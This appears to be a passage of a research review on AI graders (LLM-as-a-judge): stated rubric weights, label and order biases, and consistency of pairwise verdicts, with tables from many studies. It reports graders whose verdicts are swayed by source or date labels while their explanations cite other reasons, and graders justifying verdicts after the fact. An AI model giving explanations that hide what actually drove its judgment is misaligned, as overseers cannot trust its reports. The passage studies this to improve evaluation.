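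This is evidence that stated weights are not always invented. It also suggests that a developer could train a grader to report its weights more accurately, which RM-R1's reward for the right verdict does not do. But each character kept the same weights for every choice, whereas a grader that sets new weights for each item would have to report weights it may have used only once.

### Recomputing each verdict

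A sharper test, which doesn't need regression, is to calculate each answer's total from the weights and criterion scores the grader wrote for that item, then check whether the grader chose the answer with the higher total. This works even when the weights change from item to item, because each verdict is checked against its own weights.

The weights can be tested only on items where each answer leads on some criterion. RM-R1's sickle-cell judgment was not such an item. Suppose that one answer dominates in 60 of 100 items, and that the grader always chooses it. On the other 40, the verdict agrees with the weights half the time, no better than chance. Overall agreement is then 80 percent, even though the weights had no influence. Another check is to recalculate the verdicts with weights taken from other items. If the borrowed weights predict the grader's verdicts as well as the item's own weights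 do, the grader's choice of weights for each item adds nothing.

The marks and the verdict must also come from the same judgment. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran GPT-4.1 on the same 500 pairs of answers with the same instructions, and 21.2 percent of the outcomes changed. If a researcher took the marks from one run and the verdict from another, this variation could look like a failure to follow the weights.

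The 2025 prompt only required graders to think about their weights, so it did not produce the numbers needed for this test. RM-R1 outputs weights but no criterion scores. Amazon's Nova rubric judge outputs both and gives a separate verdict, so its users could run the test on their own data.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this with a current model. They checked each verdict against the grader's own marks for that item, but did not ask for weights. They used simple tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion, with five criteria that software could verify: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. The grader could choose A, B, "equal" or "underdetermined".

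In one condition, the instructions allowed a winner only if one answer dominated the other. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, always followed this rule. It named no winner in any of the 400 presentations where each answer led on at least one criterion, and it gave the correct verdict in all 400 where one answer dominated or the two were equal.

In the other condition, the instructions did not say how to resolve conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts, and its own marks showed a conflict every time. In 119 of these cases, it gave no reason for ranking one criterion or group of criteria above another. How often it chose depended on how the criteria were split:

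| Criteria favouring each answer | Presentations | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

When the criteria split unevenly and GPT-6.1-sol named a winner, it always chose the answer that led on more criteria. Equal weights would produce the same winners, as would many moderately unequal ones. Older graders, by contrast, seemed to prefer style, though the mechanical tasks here gave style little chance to matter. GPT-6.1-sol in effect supplied its own weights and usually did not disclose them.

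GPT-6.1-sol disclosed more on realistic answers. Pan and colleagues took 73 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, where four people had agreed on which answer was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. When it had no rule for conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of the 37 presentations where its marks conflicted, and explained the trade-off in 29 of them.

Reasoning made a large difference to smaller models. In one test, the researchers supplied the correct marks, so the models only had to apply the rule, and six open-weight models without reasoning named a forbidden winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts. In another test, three models with reasoning did so only twice in 9,720 judgments. Feuer and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction in 2025, when reasoning reduced the unexplained variance of both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Their worst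 results are therefore a poor guide to graders that reason before they answer.

A verdict can follow from the marks and still be wrong if the marks are wrong. In 23 of the MultiPref pairs, the four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect, so the strict rule allowed no winner. GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Its verdicts matched its own marks every time, because in those 16 cases it had marked one answer as at least as good as the other on every criterion.

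This could be an honest disagreement with the human raters, or the grader could have adjusted its marks to permit a winner. If it had adjusted them, it should have reported fewer conflicts under the strict rule than when it was free to choose. Over all 73 pairs, it reported 38 conflicts with the rule and 37 without it, out of 145 valid presentations each time. This is some evidence that the grader didn't adjust its marks, although a small shift could go unnoticed with so few pairs.

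## Whether a grader's reasons bend to irrelevant cues

A cue, such as a line stating that an expert wrote answer A, can change which answer a grader prefers even though the question and answers stay the same. Researchers test for this by running the grader with that line, then again with the line crediting answer B instead. If the verdict changes, the cue affected the choice, and an explanation that never mentions it leaves out an important factor. If only the explanation changes, the grader has given new reasons even though the answers are the same.

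### Labels that graders follow and do not mention

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added a sentence about each text, giving either its date (1950 or 2025) or its source (human, expert, language model or unknown). The grader had to choose one text and briefly explain why.

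On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, but 42 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini, the figures were 58 and 42 percent. Gemini also chose the first story 83 percent of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61 percent when the labels were swapped. In their explanations, the graders never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

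These cues may not always be irrelevant. A grader that cannot check a claim has some reason to favor an expert over an unknown source, and these graders had no way to detect that the researchers had invented the labels. This may excuse the verdicts, but not explanations that attribute the whole difference to the text. The request for brevity is a better excuse for those explanations, since a short explanation has to leave things out. Still, the date labels changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs, and it never gave the date as a reason.

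In a larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The labels did appear in some graders' explanations. On factual questions, the date appeared in 57 percent of Qwen3-235B's explanations, yet swapping the dates shifted its choices by 32 percentage points. On stories, the shift was 29 points, but the date appeared in only 5 percent of its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points, and the date never appeared in its explanations.

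Gender labels had no consistent effect on any grader. Ethnicity labels shifted Qwen3-235B's factual verdicts by only 3 points, although 46 percent of its explanations mentioned them. A grader's explanation can therefore mention a cue that hardly affected the verdict, or omit one that did. All six graders are old by late 2026, and newer ones may shift by different amounts.

### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

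In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) measured changes in graders' explanations as well as their verdicts. They assembled 1,000 summaries of documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology, and used five small open-weight graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the same language model paraphrased both summaries in a pair to make them about equally good. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

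Each grader judged the pairs under five conditions:

- no labels;
- "true" labels, which credited summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program that extracts sentences;
- the same labels swapped;
- placebo labels, badges that sound credible but carry no information;
- swapped labels that the researchers corrected after the grader had given a verdict.

With paraphrases by one model, the "true" labels were of course false for summary 2. The table shows how often each grader chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons when the prompt simply requested a verdict and a short explanation:

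| Grader | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts. With 1,000 comparisons, sampling error is about plus or minus 3 percentage points, far too little to explain a rise from 540 to 1,000. If the graders had been following the labels' content, swapping them should have moved most choices to summary 2, but every grader still chose summary 1 at least 750 times, and three of the five gave exactly the same totals as before the swap. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their content. A preference for whichever summary came first would explain this, but Tapwal and colleagues say they randomized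 the order.

The reported figures are also inconsistent on this point. In a separate breakdown for pairs from a single model, the swapped labels move choices 21 to 25 points towards summary 2, but the counts in the table imply a move of 26 to 49 points towards summary 1. The swapped-label results are therefore weak evidence about which way labels shift choices.

With the plain prompt, the graders changed their verdict 76 to 85 percent of the time after being told that the labels had been wrong. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B had chosen summary 1 every time under both sets of labels. If the correction experiment used the same pairs, most of their changes were away from summary 1, even though they had chosen it when shown the "true" labels from the start. They may have been reacting to being corrected rather than to the correction's content.

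To study the explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a grader gave the same verdict with and without labels. Software converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two vectors:

δ = (1 − cos θ) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Since the verdict is the same each time, a large distance means the grader justified it differently.

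The average distance between the two explanations was about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five graders, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting. These numbers are hard to accept as distances, because 0.78 implies a cosine of −0.56. That would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning, although both defend the same verdict on the same summaries. The same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28 in the paper's tests of writing style. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, and 0.75 to 0.81 would be more plausible as that share.

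Another measure concerns direction, because an explanation can change without moving towards the favoured label. It scores an explanation 1 if its meaning is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label, and 0.5 if neither is closer. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three models were between 0 and 0.10. Tapwal and colleagues treat the higher scores as signs that explanations adapt to labels. But even Mistral's average is below 0.5, so its explanations were closer to the other label more often than to the favoured one. To show that labels moved the explanations, the researchers would need to subtract the score of explanations written without labels.

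Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summarization, reported no confidence intervals, and did not measure how results vary between random seeds. They also say that the explanation measures may depend on the software that compares the texts. They have strong evidence that labels change these small graders' verdicts, but much weaker evidence that labels shift explanations in a particular direction.

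### Locking the evidence before the verdict

The same researchers tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which has four steps:

1. The grader writes a note on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support it. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are then locked against editing.
3. The grader scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
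4. It combines the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

They compared this with a simpler prompt that had the grader consider the same four criteria before deciding, but did not require quotations, locked notes or written scores. The table gives the number of ties in 1,000 comparisons, without labels and then with the "true" labels, and the percentage of verdicts that changed after the researchers corrected swapped labels:

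| Grader | Ties, criteria only | Ties, locked notes | Changed, criteria only | Changed, locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 840 → 215 | 937 → 925 | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 804 → 198 | 924 → 920 | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 710 → 76 | 824 → 825 | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 728 → 103 | 885 → 872 | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 735 → 128 | 897 → 895 | 80% | 15% |

Without labels, a list of criteria helped the graders see that most pairs were about equal. With labels, most of the ties disappeared and the graders overwhelmingly chose summary 1. With locked notes, the number of ties hardly changed.

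Criteria may even make rationalization easier. A grader with a slight preference can look for support under four criteria and will probably find a small difference to cite on at least one. Tapwal and colleagues found signs of this when they padded one summary with redundant text. With the plain prompt, 30 to 55 percent of explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising its detail, compared with 48 to 70 percent with criteria alone and 15 to 26 percent with locked notes. The padding changed 4 to 11 percent of verdicts with the plain prompt, 9 to 14 percent with criteria alone, and at most 2 percent with locked notes.

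These gains may not come from the lock. Proof-Before-Preference also makes the grader score each criterion on a coarse scale and combine the scores, so two similar summaries will often get the same total. Testing a version with scores but no lock would separate the two effects.

A grader that often answers "tie" is also less affected by cues, whether or not it judges well. If it answered "tie" every time, no label could change its verdict. Ties were usually right in this experiment because the paired summaries were nearly equal, but the results do not show that graders with locked notes can still recognize a clearly better summary.

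Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, show that graders can be stable under harmless edits without being sensitive to edits that matter. They edited scientific claims by changing either only the wording or how far the claim went beyond its evidence, and human annotators confirmed the second kind of change. At comparable settings, seven graders kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have mattered. A remedy for irrelevant cues therefore needs to do well on both kinds of edit.

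The lock also comes too late to stop some kinds of bias. In the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print, the grader can still see the labels while it writes its notes. If it already favours one summary, it can quote that summary's best passages and the other's worst, and the lock then preserves that selection. Hiding the labels where possible would be safer, though it would not help with padding or a confident tone, which are part of the text.

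The lock also does not determine who sets the weights. The prompt specifies "equal weights unless specified", so the graders did not choose any. If they could choose weights after scoring, they would know which weights favoured which summary. In the running example, either answer could still win with all six criterion scores locked, depending on the weights. To prevent this, someone would have to fix the weights before the grader reads the answers, and code would have to compute the total, as in AdaRubric.

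### Explanations that fit wrong verdicts

Checking whether an explanation supports its verdict may not catch rationalization, because an explanation can support a verdict that people disagree with. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, gave human readers 390 explanations from twelve graders, without the question or the answers, and asked them which answer each explanation favoured. When a grader's verdict disagreed with the human preference in the dataset, readers recovered the grader's verdict from 87 percent of its explanations and the human preference from only 2 percent.

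Graders explain wrong verdicts coherently, so an explanation that fits its verdict is little evidence that the verdict is right. A coherent explanation of a wrong verdict is not, on its own, evidence of rationalization, because an honest grader that misjudges an answer will also give reasons that fit its mistake.

How well an explanation fits a verdict is also poor evidence of whether it influenced that verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, varied whether graders wrote their critique before or after the verdict, then had another model check whether the two agreed. Critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it in seven of eight settings, even though they could not have influenced it. A developer who selected graders for consistency alone would therefore tend to favour after-the-fact justification. That might not harm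 accuracy, because in five of the eight settings, verdicts were more accurate when the critique was written last than when it was written first or omitted.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the standard, the opposite of the usual experiment. It used 1,000 medical conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and reversed the meaning of the criterion the grader had to apply. The grader kept its original verdict for 83.2 percent of Gemma's answers and 67.8 percent of LLaMA's. Some of these verdicts may be correct, since an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the right dose" and "states a wrong dose". But rates this high suggest that the grader often judged the answer without much regard to the criterion. If reversing a criterion has so little effect, changing its weight may have even less.

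Models leave influences out of their reasoning on other tasks too. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and counted how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites 2025 results of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Graders often return only a short final explanation, so a developer who keeps the preliminary reasoning may learn more about what influenced the verdict.

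### What labels do to weights

All these experiments concern verdicts and free-text explanations. No published study seems to have swapped the labels on a fixed pair of answers and measured how the grader's stated weights change, though two come close.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story in many styles, with GPT-4's versions in the same styles. Thirteen AI models chose GPT-4's version 49.4 percent of the time without labels, 29.8 percent with correct labels and 64.1 percent with the labels swapped. The shift of 34.3 points between the two labelings was two and a half times the shift among human readers. Haverals and Martin also report that evaluators praised a feature under one label and criticized it under the other. In a rubric, this would change the criterion scores, not the weights.

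The weights a grader effectively applies can change with an irrelevant cue. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. They varied every attribute independently, including first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. The names had little effect on average, but the model weighted qualifications such as skills and experience differently for different groups. Hoffmann and colleagues inferred these weights from the scores, so the result does not show what weights the model would have stated.

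An experiment on stated weights could combine parts of these designs. Researchers would collect a few hundred pairs of answers, A and B, in which each answer is better on at least one criterion. A grader would score both answers on each criterion without source labels. It would then reread the question and both answers, with one answer labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and write its weights. In a fresh run, it would write weights again with the labels swapped. Researchers would apply both sets of weights to the same unlabelled scores to calculate the slant, which is the change in A's margin over B when the expert label moves from B to A.

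The random error in one pair of runs, about 0.05 in the earlier example, is too large for the pair to show much about a single item. Averaging over 200 items reduces the error to about 0.0035, which is small enough to detect an average slant of 0.01.

Weights would make a cleaner test than verdicts. An expert label may be a reason to trust an answer's facts, but it is not a reason to give accuracy more weight when the expert wrote answer A than when the expert wrote answer B. If the word "expert" simply makes a grader value accuracy more, it will do so under both labellings, and the effect will cancel out when the two sets of weights are compared. This matters because the mere presence of labels had a large effect in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment.

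The researchers would also record the grader's verdict under each labelling, to check that the label changed its preference at all:

| Verdict follows the label | Weights shift towards the labelled answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The grader fits its weights to its preference |
| Yes | No | The label acts through the criterion scores, or the grader does not use its stated weights |
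| No | Yes | The verdict is stable, but the stated weights are an unreliable record |
| No | No | The grader resists this label, or the label was too weak to test it |

If only the verdict changes, the researchers can have the grader score the criteria again with the labels visible. Higher scores for the labelled answer would show that the bias is in the scoring, and blind weighting would not remove it.

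A slant of zero could also mean that a grader reported its usual weights while applying others. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could report their weights fairly accurately, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may have taught them a fact about their own preferences, which they later recalled without observing the decision. A grader that did this would report the same weights under both labellings. To detect this, the researchers could estimate the effective weights under each labelling, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for different names, and compare any change in them with the change in the stated weights.

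## Whether the standard stays the same from one comparison to the next

Developers often have a grader compare several answers to one question, two at a time. If the grader sets new weights for every pair, its verdicts can contradict one another even if each looks reasonable. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
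| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The grader compares answers A, B and C in pairs on accuracy, clarity and completeness, giving one criterion 40 percent of the weight and the other two 30 percent each. It gives accuracy the 40 percent when comparing A with B, and A wins by 2.1 to 1.9. It gives clarity the 40 percent when comparing B with C, and B wins by the same score. It gives completeness the 40 percent when comparing C with A, and C wins, again by the same score. Each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other, so there is no best answer.

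No single set of weights can produce this cycle:

A beats B only if 2w_1 − w_2 − w_3 = 3w_1 − 1 > 0, which means w_1 > 1/3. Similarly, B beats C only if w_2 > 1/3, and C beats A only if w_3 > 1/3.

The three weights would then sum to more than 1, which is impossible.

A cycle rules out a fixed weighted sum, but not every fixed standard. Suppose a grader always picks the answer that leads on more criteria, as GPT-6.1-sol did whenever the criteria split unevenly and it named a winner. B leads A on clarity and completeness, C leads B on accuracy and completeness, and A leads C on accuracy and clarity. This grader therefore picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Its verdicts also form a cycle, in the opposite direction, although its rule never changes.

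Random variation can produce cycles too. If the weights vary slightly at random around one third each, every comparison here is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so the grader would contradict itself a quarter of the time. It would produce a consistent ranking the rest of the time, so a consistent ranking is weak evidence that the weights stayed the same.

### Consistency across six answers

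*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which tests whether a grader's verdicts are consistent with one another and needs no human labels. SAGE has 650 questions, drawn from RewardBench 2 and logs of real chatbot conversations, with six answers to each. The grader compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may declare a tie.

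The six answers in the easy set come from models of very different ability, ranging from Gemini-2.5-Pro to a Llama model with one billion parameters. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set, so they are much closer in quality.

SAGE has two measures, and lower is better on both. The reversal rate is the share of pairs where swapping the order changes the verdict, for example from a win for A to a tie. The repair count is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

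| Grader | Reversals, easy | Repairs, easy | Reversals, hard | Repairs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.16 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 2.50 | 0.502 | 7.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 4.43 | 0.464 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 3.41 | 0.573 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 2.24 | 0.332 | 6.52 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent of the thirteen models tested, but it still failed the swap test on a quarter of the hard pairs. The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people. The human figure of 0.332 therefore measures how often two people disagreed, while Gemini's 0.250 measures how often its own judgment changed when the order was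 swapped.

The two measures also overlap heavily. In a consistent ranking, swapping the order never changes which answer is better, so every pair that fails the swap test needs at least one repair. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, those pairs account for at least 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of the 4.08 repairs per question. That leaves at most 0.33 for conflicts between different pairs. Overturning a verdict that was the same in both orders takes two repairs, so this happens at most about once every six questions.

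That figure may understate the conflicts, because a pair that fails the swap test can often be settled either way with one repair, which can hide a contradiction. Even so, SAGE mostly detects the effect of order, an irrelevant cue like the source labels in other experiments. It detects far fewer contradictions like the one in the example with A, B and C.

### One rubric for every pair

Feng and colleagues suspected that graders were changing their criteria depending on which answers they saw, a tendency the researchers call situational preference. To test this, they had a grader write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. On the hard set, this cut the reversal rate by 16.1 percent and the repair count by 11.0 percent. They conclude that graders "exhibit extreme situational preferences" and that explicit rubrics substantially reduce them.

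The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because most of the inconsistency remained. A reduction of 16.1 percent would lower Gemini-2.5-Pro's reversal rate from 0.250 to 0.210. If changing standards caused most of the reversals and the rubric had kept the standard the same, the rate should have fallen much further.

Feng and colleagues' rubric may not have kept the standard the same from one comparison to the next. They describe fixed criteria but don't mention fixed weights, so a grader could apply the same list to every pair and still emphasize accuracy in one comparison and clarity in the next. The grader also scores the answers afresh each time, so it could rate the same answer's clarity differently depending on the answer beside it.

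The pattern of the improvement also fits the explanation poorly. Swapping the order leaves the same two answers in view, so a standard that depended only on which answers were present would not change. Situational preference should therefore appear mainly as conflicts between different pairs, but the rubric seems to have reduced reversals instead. If the grader started with Gemini-2.5-Pro's figures, its repair count would fall from 4.08 to 3.63, while the part due to reversals would fall from 3.75 to 3.15. The remainder would rise from 0.33 to 0.48, and it would also rise from any of the other twelve models' figures. This rise need not mean that the standard varied more, since reversals can mask conflicts between pairs and there would be fewer of them. But it gives no sign that the rubric reduced those conflicts.

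Writing a rubric also makes the grader reason more about the question, which could help whether or not the rubric stays fixed. Feng and colleagues found that another model, gpt-oss-120b, became more consistent when they raised its reasoning setting from low to high. They also ran all thirteen graders without the usual explanation before the verdict. On the hard set, this raised the reversal rate of Qwen3-30B from 0.413 to 0.649 and lowered that of DeepSeek-V3 from 0.467 to 0.349. Changing how much a grader writes can therefore affect the reversal rate more than the rubric did, in either direction. Rewording the main prompt, however, made little difference to the one grader they tested that way.

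A better experiment would compare three kinds of rubric of similar length:

- one rubric per question, shared by all its pairs;
- a new rubric for each pair, written from the question alone;
- a new rubric for each pair, written with both answers in view.

If the shared rubric gave more consistent verdicts than new rubrics written from the question alone, the improvement would come from keeping the standard fixed. If rubrics written with the answers in view did worse than new ones written without them, the answers would be shifting the standard. If all three did equally well, the benefit would probably come from the extra reasoning.

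### Noise and close calls

A grader can also give different verdicts when it repeats an identical comparison. Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and found that a verdict matched the most common one for its pair at least 97 percent of the time. If each order has a 3 percent chance of an unusual verdict, noise would make about 1 − 0.97² = 5.9 percent of otherwise stable pairs fail the swap test, well below the 25 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, whose reversal rate on the hard set stayed between 0.378 and 0.379.

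Other studies have found more noise, especially when the answers are close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair. The medians were only 4 and 6 percent, but the worst pair reached 56 percent. Some of this variation comes from answer order, which Yagubyan randomized on each run. A majority vote took 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run result with 95 percent probability.

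Totals over many items hide this instability. Yorke found that reruns that changed about a fifth of the individual outcomes moved the overall benchmark score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Even a ranking can change if two models have nearly equal scores. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini grader reversed the order of two Llama models on 4 of 10 identical reruns.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such inconsistency is mostly harmless. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer i has a strength θ_i, and the probability that it beats answer j is

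P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

If the strengths of two answers differ by 0.2, the stronger answer wins 55 percent of the time, and two independent verdicts disagree almost half the time. If the strengths differ by 4, the stronger answer wins 98 percent of the time, and two verdicts disagree only about 3.5 percent of the time. A reversal therefore suggests a real mistake by the grader only when the answers are far apart in strength.

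Six small graders compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts depended more on the order in which it saw the two texts when teachers had rated them close together. It gave the same verdict in both orders 66 percent of the time on the quarter of pairs rated closest, compared with 96 percent on the quarter furthest apart.

Brocai and Becker also looked for cycles in every set of three texts or essays, counting a reversed verdict as a tie. For every grader, strict cycles like the one with A, B and C occurred in 0.0 percent of the sets. In the most common violation, a grader called A and B equal and B and C equal, but A and C unequal. A fixed standard can easily produce this result. If three answers total 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64 and the grader calls any gap below 0.05 a tie, it will find a winner only between the first and the last.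 SAGE counts this as an inconsistency, even though the weights never changed.

These results suggest that frequent cycling is unlikely, but they may not extend to rubrics with several criteria. Readability is close to a single quality, so a grader has little to reweight.

### How repeatable newer graders are

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated comparisons three to five times with 17 graders, including models released as late as March 2026. They set the temperature to 0 and turned off or limited the models' reasoning. MT-Bench has open-ended conversations rated by people, and JudgeBench has pairs labelled for objective correctness. Agreement between repeats is corrected for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

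| Grader | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Repeat agreement, JudgeBench | Order reversals, MT-Bench | Order reversals, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The best of these graders almost always repeated their verdicts, and swapping the order of the answers rarely changed them. They were much more consistent than the graders in SAGE, but their task may have been easier, since SAGE's hard pairs are closer in quality than pairs in which only one answer is correct. Order still matters a good deal on some subjective tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how graders judge advertising inside chatbot answers, swapping the order caused errors in 31.4 percent of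 verdicts on average across eight graders, and in 24.4 percent for the best grader.

Marks for single answers vary as well. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature 0. Agreement between repeats was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Small amounts of noise add up over a long rubric, even when the standard is fixed. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a geometry exam, taken by 435 students, that a model graded four times on 28 pass-or-fail criteria. Any two runs agreed on 98.4 percent of the marks, but only 49 percent of students got the same total all four times. Independent errors would produce about the same result. All four runs agreed on 97.07 percent of marks, so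 about 43 percent of students (0.9707^28) would have no changed marks, and some others would get the same total because their changes cancelled out.

### Whether stated weights repeat

These studies repeat the verdicts and marks but not the weights. The closest measurement of stated weights is in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026). In that system, a model explores a software project, writes pass-or-fail criteria for a proposed code change, and gives each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The weighting is blind, and a second model marks the change without seeing the weights.

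The researchers generated three rubrics for each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores varied by 0.081 between rubrics, about four times the 0.020 variation when the grader marked the same change again with the same rubric. The criteria fall into four categories, such as whether the code does what the task requires and whether it damages anything else. Averaged over the tasks, each category's share of the weight moved by no more than half a percentage point between rubrics.

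The weights may have changed on individual tasks even though the averages were stable. If a category gained ten points on half the tasks and lost ten on the other half, its average would stay the same. The new rubrics also had different criteria, so the change in scores can't be attributed to the weights alone.

Generating a rubric again can change the result for a particular task in other systems too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested six rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8 for each of 45 difficult tasks, and in 27 of them the outcome depended on which rubric was used. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reran a method that learns rubrics from preference data five times in full, and benchmark accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The two results are compatible because gains on some items can offset losses on others.

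Outside grading, models asked repeatedly to judge importance have varied widely in consistency. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models score how important personal attributes, such as age or political views, were for predicting a person's survey answers. Agreement between runs averaged between 0.25 and 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), models repeatedly sorted value statements by priority. Qwen3-32B produced the same order every time, while repeated sorts by GPT-5.2 had a correlation of about 0.73. How consistently a model states its weights may therefore depend heavily on the model and the task.

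No one appears to have measured this directly for graders, but the experiment would be simple. Researchers would fix the question and the criteria, then have a grader that can see the answers write weights ten times for each of the 15 pairs. The variation between repeats on one pair is noise. If the average weights differ between pairs by more than that noise can explain, the answers are changing the standard. This would test for situational preference without inferring it from contradictory verdicts.

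### Consistent and wrong

A grader that always prefers the longer answer would score perfectly on both of SAGE's measures, because its verdicts would stay the same when the answers were swapped and would rank the answers consistently by length. A grader that always prefers the first answer would fail every swap test, but it would give the same verdict whenever someone repeated a comparison with the answers in the same order.

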